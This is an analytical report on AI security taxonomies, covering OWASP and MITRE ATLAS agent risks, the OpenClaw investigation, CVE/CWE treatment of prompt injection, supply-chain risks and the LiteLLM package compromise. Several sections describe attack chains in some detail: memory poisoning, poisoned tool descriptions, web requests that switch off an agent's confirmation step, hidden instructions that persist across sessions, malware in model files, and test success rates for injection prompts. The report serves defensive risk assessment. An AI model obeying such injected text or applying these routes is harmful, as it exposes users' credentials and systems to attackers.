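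The method's eight asset types do not include servers, passwords or networks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rely on a company's existing security analysis to identify weaknesses in these components, then show how to translate each weakness into a capability over an AI asset. The eight types do not quite cover even the paper's own examples. For an agent that writes software, the paper's list of key assets includes the agent's command-line access and its credentials for a private code repository. Neither is one of the eight types, though both could matter more to the company than the model's weights.

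### The parts that agents add

An agent needs several parts that a simple chatbot does not. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. About half of its headings name or closely match one of these parts. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, gives more detail in its February 2026 investigation of weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems without continuous supervision.

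**Tools.** Tools can have bugs like any other software, but an agent can also do damage with a tool that works correctly. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, ran with all of the agent's privileges. MITRE also found that the agent needed no approval before it deleted files, used credentials or sent data out. An attacker could therefore misuse any of its tools through prompt injection, and checking the tools for bugs would not reveal this risk. OWASP has separate headings for tool misuse and unexpected code execution.

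**Memory.** Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web page text, user commands and add-on output in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry date. A sentence copied from a web page on Monday could therefore act as an instruction on Friday. OWASP calls this "memory and context poisoning". A taxonomy that covers only data and models would not lead an analyst to check the agent's memory.

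**Identities and permissions.** An agent has to log in to read a calendar or send a message, and somebody has to store its credentials. In OpenClaw, a single agent had full access to the file system, access to credentials and a network connection, with no boundaries between them. The dental practice could still be exposed after cancelling the receptionist's password if the receptionist could send instructions to an agent with its own login. OWASP lists this kind of problem as identity and privilege abuse.

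**Connecting protocols.** A protocol is a set of rules by which programs exchange information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, carries the tool descriptions in Intel's example. *MCP-38* (2026) is a taxonomy for this one protocol. It has 38 categories of threat, including poisoned tool descriptions, and these refer to OWASP's headings. This detail is useful to a developer setting up such a connection, because "tool misuse" would hardly prompt anyone to reread a tool's description after each update. However, a list this specific will need rewriting whenever the protocol changes.

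**Messages between agents.** When several agents work on the same task, one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. Intel's rule applies again, because an attacker who can influence the first agent's output can contribute to the second agent's input. The second agent may also treat the message as coming from a trusted source. OWASP lists insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade through a system under separate headings.

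OpenClaw's configuration was also vulnerable, and it is easy to leave off any such list. The settings included whether the agent must ask the user before acting. MITRE reports that text reaching the agent could switch off the agent's own security features. A company that recorded "user confirmation" as a safeguard would also need to record the setting that controls it as an asset and work out who can change it.

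### The growth of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its "tactics" are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining initial access, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. MITRE keeps adding to ATLAS, so a statement about its gaps can quickly go out of date.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, from September 2025. That version added 15 entries, most of them about agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, collecting credentials from that configuration and using its tools to send data out. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, version 5.1.0 followed in November with 84 techniques and a sixteenth tactic.

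MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, still has 16 tactics. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, put the number of techniques at 170 in August 2026. That figure probably includes sub-techniques. If so, it should be compared with 112 for version 5.0.0, which means the catalogue grew by about half in a year. Comparing it with 66, the version 5.0.0 count without sub-techniques, would make the catalogue appear to have more than doubled.

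The sixteenth tactic in ATLAS is "lateral movement", in which an attacker who has got into one system uses it to reach others. MITRE created the entry on 27 October 2025. It lists possible targets around an AI system, including databases, training pipelines and model registries (stores of finished models), as well as agents, which commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. A claim that ATLAS had no such tactic would have been correct for version 5.0.0 but wrong in early 2026. ATLAS has also had a tactic for stealing account names and passwords since 2023 and one for controlling compromised systems remotely since 2024, so by 2026 nobody could reasonably say it covered only data and models.

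Some gaps in early 2026 were real. The OpenClaw investigation produced seven new techniques, and MITRE marked the countermeasures for some of the techniques in its analysis as "still under investigation". Those techniques included malicious links, changes to an agent's configuration, and escapes from the isolated environment in which an agent runs. By May, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten new countermeasures and a switch to monthly releases. It describes work by a group of companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. The total number of countermeasures rose from 26 in version 5.0.0 to the 35 that EC-Council counted, but these totals don't show whether the three problems from February now have good countermeasures.

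A larger number of entries is also weak evidence of wider coverage. Splitting one technique into three sub-techniques makes the catalogue longer without covering any new component, and an existing entry can become much broader without changing the count, as when MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in version 5.0.0.

In the same version, MITRE began grading each technique by the evidence for it, which may be more useful than the extra entries. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. This partly answers the complaint that lists of attacks reflect what researchers study. A dental practice with only an afternoon for this work could begin with the realized techniques.

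### Should ordinary components stay on ordinary lists?

There is a good case for leaving servers and passwords out of an AI taxonomy. Security teams already have lists that cover them in far more detail than an AI specialist could reproduce. One example is ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems alone. A copy of that material in an AI taxonomy would begin to go out of date as soon as MITRE revised the original.

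Copying would also waste the reader's time. A bank's security team that already uses ATT&CK wants to know what changes when the bank installs a chatbot. If an AI list repeated several hundred familiar entries, the team would have to search for the few dozen new ones and might well miss some. Separate lists also suit large companies, where the people who manage passwords are seldom the people who train models, and each group can keep its own list up to date. On this view, NIST's taxonomy and the ENISA report are right to leave ordinary infrastructure to other publications, provided they state this.

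Attacks can combine a familiar weakness with something that only an agent has, which makes the two difficult to treat separately. MITRE describes four such cases involving OpenClaw, from late January and early February 2026.

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The configuration files behind them contained credentials for other applications, and through the chat window the researcher could get the agent to run commands with full control of its isolated environment.
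- Researchers hid a malicious instruction in an add-on and put it on a public registry, where weaknesses in the registry's interface helped to make it look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher built a web link that took over the user's computer after one click. The first step was a well-known kind of web flaw, in which a page sends requests in the user's name. Those requests changed the agent's settings, and an attacker could then switch off user confirmation and run commands outside the isolated environment.
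- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer placed hidden instructions in a web page. The agent read them, ran a script, and from then on carried the attacker's instructions into its later sessions.

In the one-click case, a web security specialist would recognise the flaw but might rate it as moderate, because on many websites it lets an attacker do little more than change a user's settings. An AI specialist might know that user confirmation was the main safeguard but have no reason to suspect that a web page could turn it off. Even if both worked carefully through their own lists, they might not see that the two facts together give an outsider control of the computer.

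MITRE concludes that such systems create "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models do not cover. This slightly overstates the novelty, since exposed control pages and forged web requests are old problems that already appear on ordinary security lists. The new element is how much an attacker gains from them. Security researchers, not criminals, carried out all four attacks, so the cases show that the combinations work but provide little evidence of how often anyone uses them. MITRE grades most of the techniques involved as demonstrated and a few as realized.

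The reply does not refute the whole argument for a division of labour. To cover the OpenClaw cases, an AI taxonomy needs to record where it connects to ATT&CK, but it does not need to reproduce ATT&CK's entries on web flaws. ATLAS already records some of these connections. In the 2026.07 file, 14 of its 16 tactics refer to the matching ATT&CK tactic, and only "AI model access" and "AI attack staging" have no counterpart there. Cunningham and Dotter take the same position, that traditional models remain essential but miss some of the routes that AI opens up. The boundary is also shifting, because the October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds techniques focused on AI.

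Intel's method deals with the meeting point more directly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a hardware specialist who knows that disturbing a chip can briefly alter the numbers stored in it. Without needing to know anything about attacks on AI, the specialist records that this fault gives an attacker the capability to make short-lived changes to a model's weights during use. A table of attack requirements then shows that this capability could help the attacker evade a classifier. Describing capabilities in shared terms lets each specialist contribute what they know.

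Even so, the argument for narrow lists holds only if the reader has the other list and someone to work through it. A bank has both, but the dental practice has a manager with many other duties, for whom "see traditional cybersecurity guidance" is close to leaving the subject out. Logins, permissions and settings determine how much harm a misled agent can do, so a taxonomy for small organisations that use agents should have its own entries for them, even if this causes some duplication. A taxonomy for specialists can leave them out if it names the list to use instead.

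The table marks each component as covered, excluded or omitted in four of these schemes. A component counts as excluded if the publication leaves it to another analysis. Three of the marks were close decisions. Cloud services count as excluded for ENISA because the report lists them as assets but defers most of the threats to them. Ordinary components count as excluded for Intel because the method takes them from a company's existing security work. ATLAS includes messages between agents only as one possible source of prompt injection. Gaps in OWASP's list count as omissions because its title shows that it is a selection of ten but doesn't identify what is missing.

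| Component | ENISA (2020) | Intel (2025) | MITRE ATLAS (2026) | OWASP agentic list (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, networks and sensors | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Omitted |
| Software libraries and platforms | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Credentials and permissions | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Test criteria and results | Covered | Covered | Covered | Omitted |
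| Agent tools and their descriptions | Omitted | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Agent memory | Omitted | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Messages between agents | Omitted | Covered | Covered | Covered |

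## Vulnerabilities

Even a complete list of a system's components can leave readers unsure what to repair. Data poisoning is a threat, but engineers can only repair the vulnerabilities that allow it, such as an upload page that accepts files from anyone or a script that downloads a dataset without checking whether somebody has changed it.

### From a threat to something to fix

Suppose a company trains a plant-identification app on photographs that its users send in. Using a data-and-model taxonomy, the company would list "data poisoning" as a risk. Any of the weaknesses below could make such poisoning possible.

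| Weakness | Repair | Who would probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| The upload page accepts photographs without a login | Require an account and limit uploads | Web developers |
| A script downloads an outside dataset without comparing its hash | Compare the hash before each use | Data engineers |
| One contractor labels the images and nobody checks them | Have a second person check a sample | The project manager |
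| Every employee can edit the finished dataset | Restrict the permission | System administrators |

If the web developers add a login to the open upload page, an attacker can still poison the data through the outside dataset, so a risk register that marks data poisoning as "treated" at that point is wrong. Somebody could also use the open page to send a file that runs code on the server, or to fill up the storage. Since one threat can exploit several vulnerabilities and one vulnerability can expose a system to several threats, renaming the entries in a list of threats won't produce a list of vulnerabilities, or vice versa.

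Whether something is a vulnerability can also depend on how an organisation uses the system. For example, a conservation charity that relies on anonymous sightings may have to keep its upload page open and check the photographs afterwards. This is a good reason for a general taxonomy to list threats but not vulnerabilities, as ENISA did in 2020. The agency describes its threat list as a baseline for later identifying potential vulnerabilities in specific use cases.

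*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a way to automate part of the assessment. It starts from the attack techniques in MITRE's ATLAS and the countermeasures ATLAS links to each one. An assessor looks for evidence of those countermeasures in a project's own files, such as its dependency lists and scan reports, and scores each countermeasure from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a feasibility level for each attack, also from 0 to 3. The assessor can trace a high level back to the missing countermeasure.

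Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects. They raised a selected group of scores to the maximum and ran the rules again. The number of attacks at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9 for KServe and from 0 to 9 for vLLM, both programs for running models. The worst attacks stayed at the same level because the measures against them were outside the selected group. Some of the improvement follows from the design of the rules, under which a stronger measure can never make an attack more feasible. The experiment shows that the method reflects repairs, but not how much harder those repairs would make a real attack.

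### How CWE, CVE and AVID record flaws

Security teams record software flaws at two levels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains, lists types of mistake, such as "missing authorization". The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme numbers individual flaws in specific products.

One recent vulnerability record concerns REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. Any logged-in user could get the product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The record, reproduced in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions (all up to 1.0.0) and the CWE number for prompt injection. An administrator can tell whether the flaw is present by checking the installed version against those listed.

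The CVE Program defines vulnerability more narrowly than risk managers do. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The password that the dental practice forgot to cancel would never get a CVE number or a patch from a supplier, because the login product worked as its maker intended.

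AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects evidence of failures in general-purpose AI, whether in a dataset, a model or a whole system. Its *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways of classifying each failure. An auditor would use the effect view, which covers security, ethics and performance. A developer would use the lifecycle view, which has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

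CVE does not cover the hospital model that makes worse predictions for young women, because nobody exploited anything. AVID could classify the problem under ethics or performance, at one of the data stages. A developer would then know roughly where to look, but the label "data preparation" would not reveal that the records came from a clinic for older men.

### The CWE entries for AI

In April 2026 MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI.

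| CWE number | Weakness |
|---|---|
| 1039 | A recognition system does not properly detect or handle inputs that somebody has altered to fool it |
| 1426 | A product does not adequately check what a generative model produces |
| 1427 | A product builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the developer's instructions from the user's text |
| 1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors |

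A developer can address entry 1426 by adding a check and entry 1434 by changing a setting. Entry 1039 is much less useful because it comes close to restating the threat of evasion, defining the weakness as an attacker's ability to fool the system. None of the 17 entries covers poisoned training data or model extraction, although both are on nearly every list of attacks.

MITRE acknowledges that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, and that much of the latest research has concentrated on attacks. CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, brought the full list to 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The release also lets entries state the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, and the prompt-injection entry now includes training as one of those phases.

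The other 13 entries in the selection are ordinary software weaknesses. One is "deserialization of untrusted data", which means rebuilding a saved object without checking it first. This is how malicious code in a saved model file runs. Another is "execution with unnecessary privileges", for which MITRE gives "excessive agency" as an alternative name. The new name fits an agent that can delete files when it only needs to read them, but software had this weakness long before there were agents.

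### What the CVE programme accepts

Organisations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many of them are software suppliers that cover their own products. The rules they follow changed most recently on 25 August 2026. An authority must not use the type of technology, including AI, as its only basis for deciding whether to assign a number. Several other rules matter for AI:

- Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities.
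- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for instance with a backdoor, may count.
- A way round an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- A flaw in a product that was never publicly available should not get a number.
- An authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

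The rule on imperfect detection probably matters most for language models, because their training to refuse harmful requests is an imperfect filter. *No CVE No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, summarises a dividing line suggested by a CVE working group on AI. Prompt injection generally shouldn't get a CVE number if it only gets past a filter, but it can if it produces a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data. A patient who got the dental assistant to write a rude poem would only have got past a filter. The assistant's supplier would have a CVE to publish if a hidden line in a leaflet made the assistant send out another patient's records.

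OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its policy as a numbering authority. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reports of them to separate channels. It also generally won't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, which it can repair without customers doing anything. Other companies do number such flaws. In November 2026 Amazon published a record for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted tool for writing software, although it had already dealt with the problem and customers had nothing to do.

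A supplier's refusal to number a flaw isn't always final. If the flaw is already public, a higher-level organisation in the CVE programme must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the number. OpenAI's policy therefore limits only what OpenAI itself will record, and the CVE list can include flaws that OpenAI declines to number.

### Why model flaws fit badly

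CVE counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. This usually works for software, where a programmer can point to the line of code that fails to check a password. A model's behaviour, however, comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and there may be no small group of them to correct. If a researcher finds 40 phrasings that get a model to give instructions for making a weapon, they could count as 40 flaws or one. When an authority is unsure, the rules recommend a single CVE number, but a record covering every jailbreak of a model would give its users almost no information.

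The same input can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the full CWE entry for prompt injection, recommends repeating each test several times, and testing again whenever the weights change. "Several" may need to be a large number. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all miss it is

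(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works one time in 20, a tester who tries it three times has about an 86% chance of never seeing it succeed. The tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who can automate the attempts can easily make that many.

Repairs also tend to be partial. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read its customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. They found that the chatbot was vulnerable because untrusted emails went into the same input as the company's instructions. To address this, they removed formatting codes from retrieved text and marked where each email began and ended.

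| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instruction split across an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The test used only one small model in a sandbox, and a real attacker could write new prompts to suit the new defences. The repair was still clearly worth making, but it doesn't fit a CVE record, which should identify the version that fixes the flaw. A version in which 15% of attacks still succeed is hard to describe as either affected or fixed.

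MITRE's examples show when a weakness can be fully fixed. One program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker types an entry number followed by a request for a pirate poem about a parrot, and the chatbot writes it. The programmer can stop this completely by rejecting any input that isn't the letters "CWE", a hyphen and a number. The dental assistant's input can't be restricted this way, because patients ask questions in their own words. In another example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret code in its instructions and reveals it when asked. Telling the agent to keep the code secret helps, but MITRE warns that confirming the problem is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring. Removing the code from the instructions is a better fix.

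Models derived from one another are also hard to fit into the CVE rules. The rules require one shared number when several products contain the same vulnerable code, and otherwise each product should get its own. A fine-tuned model has different weights from the original but may well keep the original's backdoor, and the rules on shared code don't explain how to treat weights that are partly the same. One flaw in a popular model could therefore get a single number or hundreds. Either way, someone has to keep supply chain records showing which models were derived from which.

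### The case that ordinary records are enough

Many people who run these systems think the misfit matters less than it seems. When the CVE Board (2025) discussed draft guidance on AI, the working group behind it emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models. NVIDIA argues that a CVE for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is serious.

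The vulnerability record for Kiro Web lists the tool itself as the affected product. An attacker could write content that the tool's agent would repeat to the user, and the repeated text could then run commands in the user's development environment. The attack worked in combination with particular models, and the record gives five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. One of the two weaknesses it cites is ordinary command injection. Repeating text is normal behavior for a model, and the danger came from software that let the text become a command. Amazon could correct that software without waiting for the models' developers to retrain anything.

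The CWE entry for prompt injection lists four real examples, and in three of them the attacker runs code or makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice. Both are old problems with well-understood fixes. MITRE adds that CWE describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data, so CWE can in principle cover learned flaws too.

This reply works well when a model's output has to pass through other software before it does any damage, because a developer can add a check there. It works badly when the output itself does the damage, as when a model tells a patient the wrong dose or misreads a driver's face. In these cases no command runs, and the surrounding code may have no flaws. A company that relied only on CVE records would probably protect its servers well but have no record of these failures.

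### Building vulnerability groups from incidents

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap by analysing more than 1,200 past incidents, which they sorted into 7 domains, 29 groups of vulnerabilities and over 120 finer types of failure. They then propose a score for each vulnerability, starting with likelihood multiplied by impact. An exponential function gives extra weight to severe risks, and modifiers adjust the result for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and the risk that remains after treatment. A simulation then repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to show how much the score could vary.

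A taxonomy built from incidents has an advantage over one built from research papers, because every group corresponds to something that actually went wrong. It also includes failures without an attacker, which CVE leaves out. A company could check whether its own risk register has an entry for each group.

The groups aren't all vulnerabilities, though. They range from input integrity and model behaviour to compliance and "post-deployment harms". Poor input integrity is a cause that an engineer can look for, while a post-deployment harm is a result that could follow from almost any of the other groups. This mixture is hard to avoid with incident reports, since outsiders usually see the effect and have to guess at the cause. A report on Uber's identity check could show that drivers lost their work without showing whether the training photographs, the matching threshold or the camera was at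 fault.

Muhammad and colleagues also describe their sources inconsistently. In the abstract, the 1,200 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, but the list of contributions also names AVID and an MIT tracker. Anyone repeating the sorting would need to know which sources were used, because AVID and the incident database collect different kinds of evidence. Each user can also tune the weights behind the final score, so two companies could score the same flaw quite differently, which probably makes the groups more useful than the scores.

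### Counting vulnerabilities

Published counts of AI vulnerabilities depend heavily on what they include. Wallarm, which sells protection for APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests), reported more than 400 for 2024. *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, by the security vendor Fluency Security, says Wallarm included almost any problem near an API, whether or not a model was involved. Fluency's own review of two years of published CVE records found that AI-specific vulnerabilities exist but are relatively few. The two companies disagree mainly about what makes a flaw an AI flaw, and a total is not much use without that definition.

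A count by CWE number at least has a public definition. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited the prompt-injection weakness, according to CIRCL. The whole CVE programme recorded 48,171 vulnerabilities in 2025 alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The prompt-injection records from all years equal less than 0.1% of that total.

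Even the count of 32 includes a record that has nothing to do with language models. It describes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system, that lets a user run code with an administrator's privileges. Somebody probably typed 1427 instead of 427, the CWE number for a program that looks for its code in places an attacker can control. Omissions are harder to see, because a record that cites only command injection isn't counted even if the attack began with a prompt.

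*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of several AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, in the AI supply chain, and involving adversarial attacks on AI. Separating the last two groups is more informative than reporting a single total because it should show whether flaws lie mainly in the software around models or in how models respond to hostile input.

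Comparisons over time will be harder because the way people look for flaws is changing. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described a sharp rise in reports as AI tools made flaws easier to find, along with more duplicates and false alarms. Several speakers warned that more records don't mean more risk. The programme has designed a six-month pilot for AI companies that want to assign CVE identifiers to the flaws their systems discover. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires human validation and a complete CWE classification for each record, which should make later counts more reliable.

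Counts of CVE records cannot show whether most serious AI flaws are ordinary software flaws, because CVE rules and suppliers' policies keep many model flaws off the list. This exclusion partly explains why there are few prompt-injection records, and the small number is not evidence that the attacks are rare.

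## Supply chains and the record of components

The AI supply chain consists of the outside suppliers an AI system depends on, and the data, models, software, hardware and services they provide. A company that adapts somebody else's model may unknowingly take on a backdoor, a biased dataset or a faulty library with it. Many taxonomies put all supply chain risks under a single heading, such as "supply chain attack". A dental practice using that heading would record the name of the company that sells its AI assistant, but it probably wouldn't ask where that company got the model, who labelled the training data, or what happens if the company closes.

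### From the data collector to the dental practice

Suppose a university group publishes a list of addresses of web pages about health. A large developer downloads the pages and uses them, along with much other text, to train a general-purpose base model. A small medical software firm fine-tunes the base model on questions about teeth and uploads the result to a hosting site. The company that sells the dental assistant downloads this model, uses a free software library to connect it to each practice's leaflets, and runs everything on rented cloud servers.

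| Handover | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| University group to base-model developer | Web pages change after the group lists them | The developer, if the group published hashes |
| Base-model developer to medical firm | The base model has a backdoor | The base-model developer, or possibly nobody |
| Medical firm to hosting site | Somebody uploads an altered copy under a similar name | The medical firm or the site |
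| Hosting site to assistant's supplier | The model file contains malicious code | The site or the supplier, by scanning the file |
| Software library to supplier | A new release contains malicious code | The library's maintainers or outside researchers |
| Cloud company to supplier | The servers fail, or a break-in exposes customers' data | The cloud company |
| Supplier to dental practice | The supplier switches to a different model | The supplier |

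The dental practice is missing from the last column. Its staff might notice wrong answers, but they would be unlikely to work out which handover caused them.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) explains why the start of the chain is hard to see. The university group decides what belongs in the collection but doesn't store any of it. The pages' hosts and writers may not know that the pages are in a training set and may never have agreed to it. A page can change because its owner rewrites it. An attacker can also get false material onto a genuine site before the developer collects it, even without buying a domain, and this is easy if the group does little checking.

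Hashes deal with only some of these problems, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance first published in October 2025 and expanded in March 2026. A matching hash can't rule out changes made before publication, so a page that was false from the start would pass. Similarly, the assistant's supplier can use a hash to confirm that it has the file the medical firm uploaded, but not that the firm started from a sound base model.

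A model file can also have a backdoor in its weights and, separately, malicious code in its packaging that runs when somebody opens the file. These require different checks, because scanning for malicious code won't find the backdoor and testing the model's answers won't reveal the code. The joint guidance cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept getting past the security checks on popular sharing sites. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not check, and reassemble them when the model loads. Developers can avoid much of the packaging problem by using file formats that store only weights, and the guidance says these formats rarely have significant downsides.

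### Two ways to divide the chain

The joint guidance divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It describes the risks in each part, suggests countermeasures, and gives questions a buyer can ask a supplier, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

Seven of the guidance's ten named risks concern data or models. Software and third-party services have one each, and infrastructure and hardware share one. The stated reason is that the guidance focuses on what is unique to AI and leaves the rest to general advice on supply chains. The March 2026 revision added sections on quarantining outside data and on testing whether models behave as expected, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes. Regular tests might help the dental company notice that a model has changed, whatever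 the cause.

Sheh and Geappen use only four components, but they also ask who does what with each one.

| Component | Roles | An example from the dental assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Creators, hosts, aggregators, users | The university group is an aggregator |
| Models | Creators, hosts, users | The medical software firm is a creator |
| Programs | Developers, integrators, hosts, users | The assistant's supplier is an integrator |
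| Infrastructure | Developers, integrators, hosts, users | The cloud company is a host |

One organisation can have several roles. Sheh and Geappen count documents that a system retrieves, and web pages that an agent consults, as data in the supply chain. The dental practice writes and stores its own leaflets, so it is a data creator, a data host and therefore a supplier of its own assistant. An analyst using these roles would have reason to ask who can edit the leaflets, and might then find the dismissed receptionist's password. The joint guidance mentions knowledge bases, but nearly all of its advice about data concerns training.

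The roles also help with problems that don't come from an attacker. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital that buys a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model but switches to a general one, without notifying users, when the medical model is unavailable. Both models may work as intended. The danger comes from a choice by the chatbot's developer or integrator, and the hospital can address it by requiring the chatbot to show clearly when the medical model is unavailable. None of the ten risks in the joint guidance would lead the hospital to ask about this.

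The joint guidance is much better on how attacks work and what to do about them than Sheh and Geappen's taxonomy, which has no separate entries for malware in a model file or for people extracting training data from a model. They intend it as a first step that helps organisations find out whom to ask before applying a fuller risk framework. A buyer could use the taxonomy to list suppliers, then ask each one the guidance's questions.

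"Third-party services" also overlaps with the guidance's other parts. A rented model on a cloud server is a model, a use of infrastructure and a third-party service, so three people could file the same weakness in three places. Sheh and Geappen avoid this by treating hosting as a role that any component can have. A small organisation that rents everything might still find the guidance's heading easier to use, since it describes that organisation's whole situation.

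### Suppliers that close, merge or change their terms

Most of the handover problems above involve a faulty component, but a supplier can also do harm by withdrawing a good one. If the medical software firm goes out of business, nobody may be left to correct the dental model when advice on painkillers changes. If the firm's new owner raises the price tenfold, the assistant's supplier may hurriedly replace the model with one that nobody has tested on patients' questions.

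| Problem | Joint guidance | Sheh and Geappen |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier closes or withdraws a service | Suggests continuity requirements in contracts | Mention systems becoming unavailable |
| A supplier changes hands | Notes that ownership may change and affect performance or bias | No entry |
| A supplier changes its terms or price | Suggests contract terms on some matters, such as using customers' data for training | No entry |
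| Many suppliers depend on one company | No entry | Discuss it, but leave it to other work |

Sheh and Geappen cite a Bank for International Settlements paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti on concentration in the supply chain. Nvidia's processors have few alternatives, partly because so much AI software relies on Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Nvidia relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Sheh and Geappen focus on technical sources of risk and leave this kind of business risk to Gambacorta and Shreeti.

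Concentration is easy to miss because each supplier can look reliable when considered alone. Suppose the dental practice pays for a second assistant from another company as a backup, and each assistant is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If a practice uses AI assistants from two companies, and each is down 1% of the time independently of the other, the practice will have no assistant for about 53 minutes a year. But if both companies rent servers from the same cloud provider, and that provider's failures cause half of each assistant's downtime, the practice will have no assistant for at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A list of the practice's direct suppliers would include the two companies but not the cloud provider they share.

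Prices could reasonably be left to a procurement manual, but a supplier's bankruptcy is also a security concern because it can make the assistant unavailable. Availability is one of the three properties that information security is supposed to protect, and patients who can't get an answer are no better off when the cause is commercial. The joint guidance treats the subject as a matter for contracts, which is sensible for a large buyer. The dental practice will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so its best protection may be a plan for working without the assistant.

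### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers used the software library LiteLLM to steal credentials from its users. LiteLLM is open source and connects applications to many language models. Developers often install it from PyPI, a public index of Python software.

In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the attack began with Trivy, a tool in its security-scanning process. The attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The malicious code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

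PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads. The first user reported the problem 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the files after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI hosted and removed the files, so its timing is probably more reliable.

PyPI also used the downloads to estimate how many installations automatically take the newest version. Developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so the share is roughly

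(119,000 ÷ 152) ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI gives a range of 40–50%. The remaining installations were mostly "pinned", meaning that the developer had specified an older version in advance.

The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because an automated system may install the same library many times a day. The news site it-daily.net reports in *Compromised LiteLLM Packages* that the security company CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations linked to the attackers' wider campaign. The attackers did not necessarily steal something from all of them. Some organisations may have been exposed without choosing LiteLLM, because other software, including frameworks for building agents, can install it automatically.

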